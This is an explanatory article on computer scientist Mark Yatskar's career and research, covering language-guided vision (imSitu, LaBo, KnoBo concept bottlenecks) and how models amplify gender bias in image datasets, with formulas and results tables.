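# Mark Yatskar: career and research in language, vision and machine bias

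## Yatskar's career, collaborators and research group

Mark Yatskar is a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) who works on natural language processing, computer vision and fairness in machine learning. On his homepage, *Mark Yatskar*, he divides his research into two areas, the use of language as a "scaffold" for machine vision and the role of human biases in machine learning.

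Machine learning systems learn from examples. In labelled training data, each example is paired with the right answer. A chest X-ray might come with a note that the patient has pneumonia, or a photograph with the word "cooking". People usually supply these labels, and training adjusts the system until its answers match them. Most of the systems in Yatskar's papers are neural networks, large collections of numbers that training adjusts in this way. A benchmark is a fixed set of test examples with known answers that research groups use to score and compare their systems. A good score means that a system handles examples like those in the benchmark, which may not resemble the ones it encounters in use. A vision-language model processes images and text together, so a user can show it a chart and ask a written question about it.

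### From simpler words to a doctorate on vision

Yatskar's earliest paper listed in dblp, a computer science bibliography, is *For the sake of simplicity* (2010), written with Bo Pang, Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lillian Lee. The four mined Wikipedia for lexical simplifications, which replace a hard word with an easier one, and used no labelled training data.

Images first appear in Yatskar's work in *Learning to Relate Literal and Sentimental Descriptions of Visual Properties* (2013), written with Svitlana Volkova, Asli Celikyilmaz, Bill Dolan and Luke Zettlemoyer. The paper is about connecting literal descriptions of how a thing looks, such as its shape or colour, with descriptions of the impression it makes on people. In 2014, Yatskar, Michel Galley, Lucy Vanderwende and Zettlemoyer published *See No Evil, Say No Evil*, on writing descriptions of images that already have dense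 labels. Because the labels remove most of the need to recognise what is in the image, the remaining problem is one of language, namely choosing which details a person would mention.

Zettlemoyer, a University of Washington professor who studies how computers can work with the meaning of language, became one of Yatskar's two doctoral advisers, along with Ali Farhadi, a computer vision researcher. In 2016 the three introduced situation recognition, the task of naming the activity in an image and who or what fills each role in it. Vicente Ordonez, who also works on vision and language, co-wrote with Yatskar a paper on visual common sense that year and another on situation recognition in 2017. Yatskar also continued to work on text alone. *Neural AMR* (2017), written with Ioannis Konstas, Srinivasan Iyer, Yejin Choi and Zettlemoyer, is about turning sentences into formal representations of their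 meaning and back into sentences.

Yatskar submitted his doctoral thesis in September 2017, and University of Washington records list both advisers. Choi sat on the reading committee with them. Yatskar (2017) begins the thesis, *Natural Language as a Scaffold for Visual Recognition*, by asking what exactly a vision system should recognise. Researchers had proposed many answers, from edge detection (finding the outlines in an image) to semantic segmentation (marking which pixels belong to which kind of thing). Yatskar's own answer is to use language as a guide, and his homepage still gives the reasoning. People already use language to pass on what matters about the world, so a researcher can extract that knowledge and use it to set explicit expectations for a vision system. Yatskar argues that systems built this way can need less data, be easier to interpret and cover more of what people can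 do.

### The Allen Institute years

Between his doctorate and Penn, Yatskar spent several years as a Young Investigator, an early-career research post, at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle. He worked there with the computer vision team, Prior, and with Aniruddha Kembhavi. Yatskar and Kembhavi's joint papers include *Grounded Situation Recognition* (2020), with Sarah Pratt, Luca Weihs and Farhadi, and RoboTHOR (2020), a platform for training robots in simulation and then testing them in the real world.

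The same collaborators also developed Iconary, a version of the drawing game Pictionary, though the paper appeared after Yatskar moved to Penn. One player, the Drawer, conveys a phrase using only icons. The other, the Guesser, tries to identify it, and the Drawer revises the picture in response to the guesses. In *Iconary*, Clark, Salvador and colleagues (2021) trained models on more than 55,000 games between human players. Players use stock scenes and visual metaphors when a word is hard to draw, so naming the objects in the picture is often not enough to win. The trained models played skilfully, even with words that had not appeared in training, because they could use the world knowledge a language model had already learned.

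Yatskar did his gender-bias research in the same years with a different group of people. He, Kai-Wei Chang, Ordonez, Jieyu Zhao and Tianlu Wang wrote three papers together between 2017 and 2019, and a fourth with Ryan Cotterell. Zhao was first author of three of the four and Wang of the other. The papers cover image labelling, the numerical representations of words that language systems use, and coreference, the problem of working out whom a pronoun refers to. The first, *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), showed that a trained model can associate an activity with one gender more strongly than its training data do. It won the Best Long Paper Award, the only prize listed on Yatskar's homepage, at that year's EMNLP, a major conference on language processing.

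Chang and Yatskar also worked with Liunian Harold Li, Da Yin and Cho-Jui Hsieh on VisualBERT (2019), an early vision-language model. In *What Does BERT with Vision Look At?* (2020), the same five studied what a model of this type had learned. They found that some of its "attention heads", components that determine which parts of the input affect which others, matched the name of a thing to the region of the image showing it. Some heads also connected a verb to the regions showing the people or objects involved in the action.

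Yatskar turned to dataset bias with Christopher Clark, another of Zettlemoyer's doctoral students. Dataset bias refers to patterns that predict the label in training data but may not hold elsewhere. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer published two methods for reducing models' reliance on these patterns, one in 2019 and one in 2020. Clark's thesis, *Training Models to Ignore Dataset Bias*, followed in 2020, and Clark then also took up a Young Investigator post at the Allen Institute.

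Yatskar worked with Eunsol Choi, Zettlemoyer and others to build QuAC (2018), a benchmark of questions asked during a conversation. In 2019 he published a qualitative comparison of QuAC with two similar benchmarks, CoQA and SQuAD 2.0. It is his only single-author paper apart from his thesis.

### Penn and the "whylab"

*CIS Welcomes New Faculty for Fall 2020* (Ives, 2020) announced Yatskar's arrival as Assistant Professor in Penn's Department of Computer and Information Science. He taught a course called Language and Vision that autumn. His faculty entry at Penn's robotics laboratory (GRASP Lab, *Mark Yatskar*) and Penn's news reports from 2024 give the same rank.

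Yatskar's research group, "whylab", takes doctoral and master's students. Penn CIS lists two of the doctoral students, Yue Yang and Josh Ludan, as jointly advised by Yatskar and Chris Callison-Burch, a professor in the same department. Between 2021 and 2023 Yatskar taught Computational Linguistics four times and a course on efficient language processing once. In 2021 he also helped give a conference tutorial on crowdsourcing, the practice of paying many non-experts online to write or label data. In *Crowdsourcing Beyond Annotation*, Suhr, Vania and colleagues (2021) built the tutorial around case studies, arguing that researchers mostly relied on custom and personal experience to run such projects and that talks seldom covered the details that determine data quality.

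Most of the Penn papers fall into two clusters. One continues the work on language and images, and centres on Callison-Burch, Yang and Artemis Panagopoulou. *Visual Goal-Step Inference using wikiHow* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2021) is an early example. It tests whether a model given a written goal can pick, from four images, the one that shows a plausible step towards that goal. The paper uses 772,277 images of people doing things, taken from wikiHow, a site of how-to guides. The task was hard for the best models of the time, but training on it raised accuracy on other collections of instructional material by 15 to 20 per cent. Yang later led the group's work on concept bottlenecks, classifiers that score an input on human-readable concepts and decide from those scores alone.

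Panagopoulou was first author of *Contra4*, a more recent test in which a model gets a question and several candidates, each of which may be an image, an audio clip, a video or a 3D object, and must choose the one that fits. Panagopoulou, Xue and colleagues (2025) reported that the strongest models they tried reached 56 per cent accuracy overall, and 42 per cent when all four kinds of material were included.

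The other cluster is about text and uses subject experts to check language models' answers. Chaitanya Malaviya is first author on most of these papers, several of them written with Dan Roth, a language-processing researcher at Penn. For *ExpertQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2024), 484 participants from 32 fields wrote questions from their own areas. They then judged language models' answers, including whether the cited sources supported each claim, and improved the answers. The resulting dataset has 2,177 questions with checked answers. Using experts avoids a weakness of crowdsourced evaluation, since a layperson can't easily spot a confident mistake about law or medicine.

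A second paper from the same year asked how a model should explain an answer if people are going to correct it. Malaviya, Subin Lee, Roth and Yatskar showed users wrong answers along with the model's reasoning, laid out in various formats, and asked for corrections in plain language. They then fed the corrections back to the model. The format made a difference twice over, to how easily people could give useful feedback and to how well the model could act on it. In a separate study with correct answers, users reported more understanding and trust when the explanation pointed to the source text and reasoned in depth. (Reported trust is a slippery thing to aim for, of course. Everyone in that second study was looking at answers that happened to be right.)

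*Dolomites* (Malaviya, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to professional writing. Hundreds of experts in 25 fields described 519 tasks that they do methodically, such as writing a lesson plan or a differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms). The experts also revised model-written drafts to produce 1,857 worked examples.

### Work with medical researchers

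Yatskar's research comes closest to practical use in radiology. In June 2024 Penn's ASSET Center, which works on trustworthy AI, funded six joint projects between engineers and medical researchers. *Six Interdisciplinary Projects Receive Support from ASSET Center Seed Grants* (Pappas, 2024) lists one led by Yatskar and James Gee, a professor of radiology. Their project addressed domain shift, in which a system that reads X-rays well at one hospital may do badly at another, or fail outright after a slight change in the data. They proposed to use language models to distil physicians' knowledge from sources such as PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database of medical papers, and build it into the classifier. They planned to target conditions visible on chest X-rays, including COVID-19, pneumonia and cancer.

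Yatskar, Gee, Yang, Callison-Burch and others had already posted a paper on the method, called KnoBo, the month before, and the machine learning conference NeurIPS later accepted it as a spotlight presentation. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, partly funded the work. Yatskar has also given a talk to a medical audience about making PubMed usable for medical AI, according to *Mark Yatskar, PhD*, a speaker page from the biostatistics and informatics department (DBEI) at Penn's medical school.

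### Molmo and CoSyn

Yatskar continued to work with the Allen Institute's vision researchers. Holodeck (2024), a system that generates 3D environments from text descriptions, has Yang as first author and shares five authors besides Yatskar with RoboTHOR. Later that year, the institute released Molmo, a family of vision-language models with open weights (anyone can download the trained model) and open training data. *Molmo and PixMo* (Deitke, Clark and colleagues, 2024) has about fifty authors, including Yatskar, Callison-Burch and Yang, as well as Farhadi, Kembhavi and Clark. Because the list is so long, Yatskar's inclusion is better evidence of a working relationship than of any particular contribution.

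CoSyn is a smaller project, with eleven authors, and its design is easy to follow. Vision-language models were poor at reading images full of text, such as charts, forms and labels, and the reason was a shortage of varied training examples. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Text-Rich Image Understanding via Code-Guided Synthetic Multimodal Data Generation*, made the examples artificially:

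1. Someone names a type of image, for instance "nutrition fact labels".
2. A language model that handles only text writes a program, in Python, HTML, LaTeX or another such language, that draws an image of that type.
3. Running the program produces the image.
4. A text-only language model reads the program and writes questions and answers about the image.

In the last step, the model that writes the questions doesn't need the picture, because the code already specifies what is in it. If a bar in a chart stands at 37, the program contains that number, so nobody has to label anything by hand.

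The team produced 400,000 images and 2.7 million rows of training data this way. Across seven benchmarks, models trained on the collection outperformed comparable open models, including Llama 3.2, as well as the proprietary GPT-4V and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the comparison reflects the state of the field in early 2025. The method can also produce examples that teach a model to point at the right spot in an image, which is useful for software that has to click on things.

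### Stated aims and public statements

Yatskar writes that people can unknowingly bias a machine learning system at every stage, through the labels they give, the data they collect and the way they design the model. The system may then fail when the data change, or fall back on gender-biased predictions when it is uncertain. On this view, the X-ray classifier that breaks down at a new hospital and the image labeller that tags cooks as women by default have related faults. His stated aim is to "characterise and control" how such biases pass from people to machines.

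Yatskar's preferred remedy is to make a model's workings readable. In *Research Statement*, he argues that tying a model's behaviour to language can yield "auditable and debuggable" representations, and that the resulting models are more reliable and more ethical to deploy.

He made much the same case to a general audience in October 2024, in an interview about KnoBo for *Training Medical AI with Knowledge, Not Shortcuts* (Scheffler, 2024). The article describes a Stanford system for spotting dangerous skin lesions that had learned to flag photographs with rulers in them, because most of its pictures of malignant lesions included one. "Neural networks easily overfit on spurious correlations," Yatskar said, meaning that they learn coincidences in their training data. He contrasted the usual procedure of giving a system a great deal of data and letting it work things out with the staged education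 of a doctor, who learns from textbooks before seeing patients. He was also hopeful about medical AI, which he said could help people who have no access to a qualified clinician.

Those remarks are about particular systems and how they fail. Yatskar does not appear to have taken a public position on AI regulation or on the larger risks that some researchers expect from advanced AI.

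## Using language to structure what vision models recognise

Researchers have usually chosen by hand what a vision system should recognise, and the resulting lists have odd gaps. Stanford-40, a collection of action photographs, has a category for cutting vegetables but none for cutting grass. In his thesis, Yatskar proposes taking the list from language instead.

Yatskar gives practical reasons for this. People can describe a picture without any training, so descriptions are cheap to collect, and existing software can split the sentences into parts. Users also already know a system's categories if they are ordinary words. One drawback is that language can distinguish actions that look the same in a photograph, such as opening and closing a door. Another is that several labels can be correct for the same thing, as when a boy is a "person", a "male" and a "male child". And because people combine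 words freely, a system built on language has to handle many combinations that never appear in its training data.

### Situation recognition and imSitu

Situation recognition applies the idea to events. A situation consists of a verb and a noun for each of the roles that go with the verb. Yatskar, Zettlemoyer and Farhadi (2016), in *Situation Recognition*, use the example of a man shearing a sheep. The verb is "clipping", and the roles are as follows:

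| Role | What it asks | Noun |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Who is clipping? | man |
| Item | What is he clipping? | wool |
| Source | What does it come from? | sheep |
| Tool | What is he using? | shears |
| Place | Where is he? | field |

Another photograph shows a vet clipping a dog's claws. The verb and roles are the same, but the nouns are now vet, claw, dog, clipper and room. The label "clipping" alone would not distinguish the two pictures, though they look very different. A list of objects (man, sheep, field) would fit a man feeding a sheep as well as a man clipping one.

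The verbs and roles come mainly from FrameNet, a dictionary in which linguists recorded the roles each English verb can take. The nouns come from WordNet, which groups words by meaning. Annotators went through 9,683 candidate verbs and kept 1,053 that a person could reliably recognise in an image, which ruled out verbs like "presuming". Of these, 504 remained after further checks on whether suitable pictures could be found at a reasonable price.

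Three crowd workers then labelled each of 126,102 images to make imSitu, which contains 1,788 verb-specific roles, 11,538 nouns and 205,095 different situations. At least two of the three workers chose the same noun for 76.8 per cent of roles, which is high given that they had 80,000 nouns to choose from. Many of the disagreements were about place, because a person reading could be described as at a desk, in an office or simply inside. "Man" appears in 798 of the roles, more than any other noun, and the collection's gender imbalance later became a research subject.

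The first system for the task scored the verb and all the roles together:

p(situation | image) ∝ score(verb) × the product of score(verb, role, noun) over all the roles

The model's top guess had the right verb for 32.3 per cent of test images, and the verb and every role right for 14.2 per cent. To find out whether the structure helped, Yatskar and colleagues trained separate models for objects and activities on the same images. Predicting whole situations raised object accuracy from 64.1 to 72.7 per cent, but activity accuracy only from 31.1 to 32.3 per cent. Knowing the event helped with identifying objects much more than the reverse.

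### Why most combinations are rare

The nouns and roles in imSitu can form more than 20 million pairs, but the dataset has about 1.5 million annotations. Most of the possible pairs are nonsense, but many make sense. People can carry almost anything, so no training set will include every noun that could fill the "item" role of "carrying".

The problem varies by verb. For "flossing", about 0.7 per cent of the nouns in held-out images had never filled the same role in training. For "putting" it was 15.5 per cent, even after the team had collected the maximum of 400 images. Yatskar, Ordonez and colleagues call this semantic sparsity in *Commonly Uncommon* (2016), which appeared at a conference in 2017. They found that 35 per cent of imSitu's development images involve at least one role-noun pair with fewer than ten training examples, and that accuracy falls when even one pair is rare.

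The original system made matters worse, because it learned separate weights for every combination of verb, role and noun. If *g* is the list of numbers that a neural network produces for the image, the score was

score(verb, role, noun) = *g* · θ(verb, role, noun)

Here θ is a set of weights that belongs to that one combination. What the system learned from pictures of people carrying babies was therefore little help with pictures of people feeding them. The new method gives each noun a single vector, *d*, which all roles share. Each verb-role pair has a matrix, *H*, that picks out the aspects of the image relevant to that role. A third set of weights, *A*, is common to every combination:

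score(verb, role, noun) = *gᵀA*(*d* ⊗ *gᵀH*)

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. The new score shares all its weights across combinations, so every picture of a baby helps to train the vector for "baby". The team kept the old score alongside the new one for combinations with at least ten examples, because the same object or activity can look different in different combinations. For example, a sleeping horse doesn't look much like a swimming horse, or at all like a sleeping person.

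The team also collected more images from the web. A program turned pieces of labelled situations into about 40,000 search phrases, such as "man carrying baby", which returned 5 million images. Results for rare phrases were very noisy, often showing the right object without the activity, so the team used a trained model to pick out the most plausible images and trained again on those.

With both changes, the system's top five guesses included the right verb for 62.6 per cent of test images, up from 58.9. The average over eight accuracy measures rose from 36.3 to 39.5. On images with rare combinations, which motivated the work, the average rose only from 21.3 to 23.0, and the share for which the top guess was right in every detail fell from 3.1 to 2.5 per cent. Adding web images to the old system lowered its average on rare cases, so the extra data helped only with the shared noun vectors.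 The improvement was largest for combinations with 5 to 35 training examples, and the problem remained mostly unsolved for those with fewer than 5.

### VisualBERT and the move to CLIP

*VisualBERT* (Li, Yatskar and colleagues, 2019) learned the connections between words and images through training, without hand-labelled roles. It builds on BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. An object detector cuts the image into regions, and the network treats each region as another word, so every layer can relate any word to any region. The team trained the model on about 100,000 images with five captions each, to fill in hidden caption words and to tell whether a caption belonged to the image. The model answered 70.8 per cent of questions correctly on a standard test about images, against 68.7 for the best comparable system. ViLBERT, released at about the same time, kept separate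 networks for text and images. The field later moved towards models that were easier to scale up, notably OpenAI's CLIP. CLIP turns an image into one vector and a piece of text into another, and its training brings matching pairs together. Multiplying the two vectors gives a score for how well the text fits the image.

### LaBo: a classifier that decides from descriptions

That score made it easy to build a concept bottleneck, a classifier whose prediction is *f*(*g*(*x*)), where *g* turns the image *x* into scores on readable concepts and *f* turns those scores into a label. A user can inspect the concept scores to see why the classifier went wrong. Earlier versions needed experts to choose the concepts and people to label them, and were often less accurate than black-box classifiers, whose internal features have no readable meaning.

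Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, automated the process. Their method, LaBo, has four steps:

1. **Propose.** GPT-3, a language model, answers prompts such as "describe what the axolotl looks like". It writes 500 sentences per class, which another model cuts into short phrases. A program then removes the names of the classes, since a concept that contained the answer would explain nothing.
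2. **Select.** An algorithm picks, by default, 50 concepts for each class. It favours concepts that fit few classes, and sets that cover the full range of GPT-3's suggestions without repetition.
3. **Score.** CLIP scores the image against every selected concept.
4. **Decide.** A linear layer multiplies each concept score by a weight for each class and adds up the results. The class with the highest total wins.

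The selection step maximises

*F*(*C*) = α Σ *D*(*c*) + β Σ max sim(*s*, *c*)

where the first sum runs over the chosen concepts *c* in *C*, and the second over all the candidates *s*. *D*(*c*) is high when CLIP associates a concept with only a few classes. The second term takes each candidate's similarity to its nearest chosen concept, so it rewards a varied set. Adding concepts one at a time, always taking the most valuable next, is guaranteed to get within a constant factor of the best possible value.

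The three concepts with the largest weights for "badger" are "short legs and long body make it an excellent digger", "black-and-white striped fur" and "coat is very shaggy". CLIP scores a photograph on these and on the concepts for every other class, and high scores on the badger concepts raise the badger total. The linear layer is initialised so that each concept has a higher weight for the class GPT-3 was describing when it generated that concept.

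The main comparison was with a linear probe, a black-box classifier that works directly from CLIP's image features. Mean accuracy over 11 image collections, in per cent, was:

| Training images per class | Linear probe | LaBo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.7 | 63.4 |
| 2 | 65.1 | 68.1 |
| 4 | 72.3 | 72.1 |
| 8 | 77.4 | 76.2 |
| 16 | 81.5 | 79.1 |
| All available | 87.4 | 85.7 |

GPT-3's descriptions help LaBo a great deal when there is only one example to learn from. The advantage is gone by four examples, and with all the data LaBo is slightly behind. That is a fairly small loss for a readable classifier, provided that each concept's wording accurately describes what the classifier detects.

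### KnoBo: adding medical knowledge

KnoBo adapts the design to chest X-rays and skin lesions, and is meant to stay accurate under domain shift, such as a change of hospital. In *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (2024), Yang, Gandhi and colleagues changed three parts of the design.

To find the concepts, a search program looks up each diagnosis in a medical source, such as textbooks or 5.5 million PubMed articles, and GPT-4 turns the passages into questions like "Is there ground-glass opacity?" (a hazy patch on the lung). Each new question is then used as another search, until there are 150 questions.

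KnoBo also uses its own concept detectors instead of CLIP's raw scores. For X-rays, the team started with a collection of 377,110 images with clinical reports. They used a language model to label whether each concept was present according to the reports, then trained a small classifier for each concept on those labels. No such collection existed for skin lesions, so the team used GPT-4V, a vision-language model, to caption 56,590 images.

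Finally, before training, a language model predicts whether each concept should count for or against each diagnosis. Training penalises the linear layer for departing from those predictions, which makes its weights less likely to reflect coincidences in the data.

The team tested KnoBo on 20 datasets, ten for each kind of image. Half were ordinary. In the other half they planted a misleading pattern, for instance by taking the positive training cases from one sex and the negative cases from the other, then reversing the arrangement in the test. The remaining patterns involved age, race or skin colour, hospital or data source, the patient's position and the site of the lesion. Mean accuracies, in per cent, were:

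| Classifier | X-ray, pattern holds | X-ray, pattern reversed | X-ray, ordinary | Skin, pattern holds | Skin, pattern reversed | Skin, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned vision network | 96.7 | 17.0 | 70.2 | 95.6 | 47.6 | 84.3 |
| Linear probe | 95.2 | 30.7 | 73.8 | 91.9 | 52.1 | 82.8 |
| Black box trained on the concept data | 86.9 | 55.1 | 67.0 | 88.9 | 59.1 | 77.2 |
| KnoBo | 89.7 | 58.8 | 73.1 | 86.0 | 70.5 | 78.1 |

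KnoBo beat the fine-tuned network by 41.8 points on reversed X-rays and 22.9 on reversed skin images. These tests have two equally common answers, so guessing would score 50. The fine-tuned network scored 17 on the X-rays because it relied on the planted pattern, which led to wrong answers. KnoBo's 58.8 means that it mostly avoided this error, not that it read X-rays well, and it scored only 38.8 when the pattern was age.

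On ordinary X-rays, KnoBo was only 0.7 points behind the linear probe. On ordinary skin images, it was 6.2 points behind the fine-tuned network, which Yang and colleagues attributed to the lack of a large collection of skin images with text.

The table also suggests that most of the improvement on reversed X-rays didn't need a bottleneck, since a black box trained on the same concept data reached 55.1 per cent. The bottleneck made a bigger difference for skin lesions. The documents added little to the scores. Averaged over planted and ordinary X-ray data, PubMed concepts scored 73.7 and textbook concepts 72.4, against 72.9 for concepts that GPT-4 wrote without looking anything up. The documents do, however, give every concept a source that a doctor can check.

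### Does a high score mean the concept is there?

A bottleneck guarantees that the decision comes from the concept scores, but not that a score named "striped fur" measures striped fur. LaBo's own examples give reason to doubt that such names are accurate. One of the three most heavily weighted concepts for "horse" is "large bed in the back for carrying cargo", yet LaBo correctly classified 97.8 per cent of the image collection that includes horses. The top concept for the Barberton daisy is the scientific name of the dandelion, and no photograph could show a scientific name, yet accuracy on the flower collection was 99.4 per cent.

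To test this, Yang and colleagues showed people the ten images that CLIP ranked highest for a concept and asked which of them the phrase described. People accepted 14.1 per cent of the images, averaged over the 11 collections. For randomly selected concepts, they accepted 22.5 per cent. Some of the pictures were too small to judge easily, but that doesn't explain the difference. The selection step favours specific, distinctive phrases, which raise accuracy but are harder for CLIP to match to images.

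High accuracy may not depend on what the concepts mean. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023), Yan, Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-3's descriptions of birds with random English words. With 512 phrases, the random words worked as well as the descriptions, but with 64 they did far worse. The researchers' explanation is that random phrases point in nearly unrelated directions, so once there are as many phrases as numbers in CLIP's image vector, the scores preserve almost all the information in that vector. LaBo's default for the 200 bird species is 10,000 concepts, which is too many to be much of a bottleneck. The random-word comparison used an ordinary linear layer, without LaBo's restrictions on the weights, so it is not an exact test of LaBo. Yan and colleagues also reached 60.3 per cent accuracy on the birds with 32 well-chosen attributes, about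 the same as LaBo with 200 in their tests.

The most direct evidence is from Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*. They compared CLIP's scores for a concept, such as a bird's tail, on images of the same class with and without it in view, and on images of a class that lacks it:

| Collection | Same class, concept visible | Same class, concept not visible | Other class, concept absent |
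|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 |
| Monuments | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 |
| Everyday objects | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 |

CLIP's scores for a concept hardly change when the concept disappears from the image, but they drop when the class changes. In 40 to 50 per cent of comparisons, the images without the concept scored higher. The score therefore mostly reflects the class of the object, and an explanation built on it can be circular. For example, the classifier picks "badger" because "striped fur" scores highly, and "striped fur" scores highly because the animal looks like a badger.

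Showing that concepts drive the prediction doesn't answer this objection. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) tests whether they do by removing the most influential concepts and measuring how far the score for the class falls. That score is the sum of the concepts' contributions, so removing the same concepts would lower it by the same amount even if every concept had the wrong name.

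Researchers are now trying to fix the method. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) distinguishes between detecting concepts more reliably and preventing leakage, where information about the label passes through the concept scores. Kazmierczak and colleagues work on detection. They separate the part of CLIP's score that comes from the object from the part that comes from its surroundings, and report only a limited loss of accuracy. In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) address leakage by replacing the scores with text. A vision-language model describes the image, a program deletes class names, and a text classifier decides from the description alone. Cagliyan and colleagues report competitive accuracy. Using text stops hidden image features from reaching the classifier, but a caption can also be wrong. A model that recognises a species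 could describe its usual markings even when they aren't visible.

KnoBo's trained detectors are the best reply in Yatskar's own work. When the team replaced them with CLIP's scores, overall accuracy fell from 73.7 to 69.9 per cent on X-rays and from 78.2 to 73.4 per cent on skin lesions, so better detectors clearly matter. But this doesn't prove that a detector for lung collapse responds to the collapse itself. It learned from reports, and could have learned to detect anything that tends to accompany a collapsed lung. Two medical students rated the PubMed X-ray concepts 2.77 out of 4 for how easily someone could verify them from an image, but they didn't judge the detectors' answers. A much better test would be to compare a detector's scores on X-rays that share a diagnosis but differ in whether the sign is present.

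## How models amplify gender bias, and how to measure and reduce it

If two thirds of the cooks in a set of training photographs are women, a model that only reproduces this bias in the data will also label about two thirds of cooks as women. Bias amplification occurs when a model's predictions link a group and an activity more strongly than its training data do. Collecting more balanced photographs may reduce the bias in the data but leave the amplification almost unchanged.

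### Measuring amplification in two image collections

In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao and colleagues looked for amplification in two tasks. The first was situation recognition on imSitu, where they kept 212 verbs for things people do, with about 60,000 images, and took gender from the noun in the agent role. The second was listing the objects in pictures from MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. COCO has no gender labels, so they looked for "man" or "woman" in the captions and dropped images whose captions mentioned both. They tested 66 types of object that often appear with people. Both models predicted gender jointly with the verb or the objects, so a guess about one could influence the other.

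The bias score of an output *o* (a verb or an object) towards a gender *g* is

*b*(*o*, *g*) = *c*(*o*, *g*) / Σ *c*(*o*, *h*)

where *c*(*o*, *g*) is the number of images that combine the two, and the sum runs over both genders *h*. A score above 0.5 means that the output leans towards *g*. If *b*′ is the same score computed from the model's predictions, then

mean amplification = (1/|*O*|) Σ [*b*′(*o*, *g*) − *b*(*o*, *g*)]

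The sum covers only the pairs that lean towards *g* in training, and |*O*| is the number of verbs or objects.

For "cooking", the shares were:

| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 67% | 33% | 34 points |
| Predictions | 84% | 16% | 68 points |
| Predictions after correction | 80% | 20% | 60 points |

The paper's abstract describes cooking as "over 33% more likely" to involve women in the training data, and gives 68 per cent for the trained model. These figures are the percentage-point gaps in the last column. Women outnumbered men two to one among the cooks in the training data and more than five to one in the predictions. Under the formula, cooking's amplification is 0.84 − 0.67 = 0.17. This is half the increase in the gap, because every point that women gain is also a point that men lose.

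Both collections were skewed towards men, who were the more common agents for 64.6 per cent of the verbs and appeared more often with 86.6 per cent of the objects. On images held out from training, mean amplification was 0.050 for verbs and 0.036 for objects. It was higher, at 0.072 and 0.081 respectively, for verbs and objects with a bias score over 0.7 in the training data. Men made up 40.2 per cent of the people "serving" in the training data but only 12.2 per cent in the predictions. The model amplified bias for fewer than half of the verbs (45.75 per cent).

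Models amplify bias partly because a classifier must give a single answer. Suppose 100 photographs of cooks give no clue to gender, and the model correctly estimates a 67 per cent chance that each shows a woman. If it always outputs the more likely answer, it will label all 100 as women. Zhao and colleagues note the same tendency in simpler classifiers, which can score well on unbalanced data by always predicting the majority label.

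### Correcting the predictions without retraining

The team's remedy changes how the trained model selects its answers, without retraining it. For each verb, the share of men across all predictions must stay within 5 percentage points of the share in the training data, which for cooking means between 28 and 38 per cent.

Nobody can check such a limit one image at a time, and finding the best answers for thousands of images at once is too hard to do directly. Lagrangian relaxation, a standard optimisation technique, replaces each limit with an adjustable penalty:

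1. Set every penalty to zero and predict each image as usual.
2. Count the men and women predicted for each verb, and work out by how much the counts exceed each limit.
3. Raise the penalty on every limit that the predictions break, and lower it, though never below zero, where there is room to spare.
4. Predict each image again with the penalties included. If too few cooks are men, "man" now scores a little better for cooking, and the images on which the model was nearly undecided switch first.
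5. Repeat until the predictions meet every limit, or stop after 100 rounds.

In symbols, the fourth step maximises

total score − Σ *λⱼ* × excess*ⱼ*

and the third sets each new penalty *λⱼ* to max(0, *λⱼ* + 0.1 × excess*ⱼ*). With the penalties fixed, the problem splits back into separate images, so the model's original prediction method still works.

The results on the test images were:

| | imSitu before | imSitu after | COCO before | COCO after |
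|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean amplification | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.021 |
| Limits broken | 149 | 102 | 38 | 16 |
| Accuracy (%) | 24.14 | 24.01 | 45.40 | 45.38 |

Amplification fell by 40.5 per cent on imSitu and 47.5 per cent on COCO, with almost no loss of accuracy, though the two collections use different accuracy measures and can't be compared on that point. But the procedure often missed its targets. Nearly half of the imSitu verbs remained outside their limits, and the predicted share of men in cooking images reached only 20 per cent. The method also needs a large batch of images with roughly the same mix of people as the training data, so it doesn't help someone who submits a single photograph.

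### Base rates and direction

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found that the 2017 formula could get the direction of a bias wrong. In COCO, men are about 71 per cent of the people pictured overall but only 56 per cent of those pictured with ovens, so ovens are associated with women. The formula counts "oven" as a male object because most of the people pictured with ovens are men. When the model strengthened the association with women by predicting even fewer men with ovens, the formula recorded a reduction in bias.

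Wang and Russakovsky's other main complaint was that the measure did not distinguish the direction of the amplification. For keyboards, the share of men rose from 70 per cent in the training data to 83 per cent in the predictions. Either the model was more likely to report a keyboard when the picture showed a man, or it was more likely to report a man when the picture showed a keyboard. They separated the two effects and found that the fault was in the gender prediction. The model labelled too many people with keyboards as men, but it reported keyboards too rarely in pictures of men.

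Their replacement is

directional amplification = (1/(|*A*||*T*|)) Σ ±Δ

where *A* is the set of groups and *T* the set of tasks, such as detecting an oven. The sign is plus if a group *a* and a task *t* occur together more often than chance would produce, that is, if *P*(*a*, *t*) > *P*(*a*)*P*(*t*), and minus otherwise. Δ has two versions:

- **From gender to object:** *P*(predicted *t* | *a*) − *P*(*t* | *a*)
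- **From object to gender:** *P*(predicted *a* | *t*) − *P*(*a* | *t*)

Wang and Russakovsky masked the people in COCO images and measured amplification in each direction separately. With the new measure, it fell from 0.0009 to −0.0051 in the first direction and rose from 0.0267 to 0.0491 in the second. With the people hidden, the model had to guess their gender from the objects around them. Under the 2017 formula, amplification rose from 0.0101 to 0.0193, which could suggest that hiding gender had made the bias worse.

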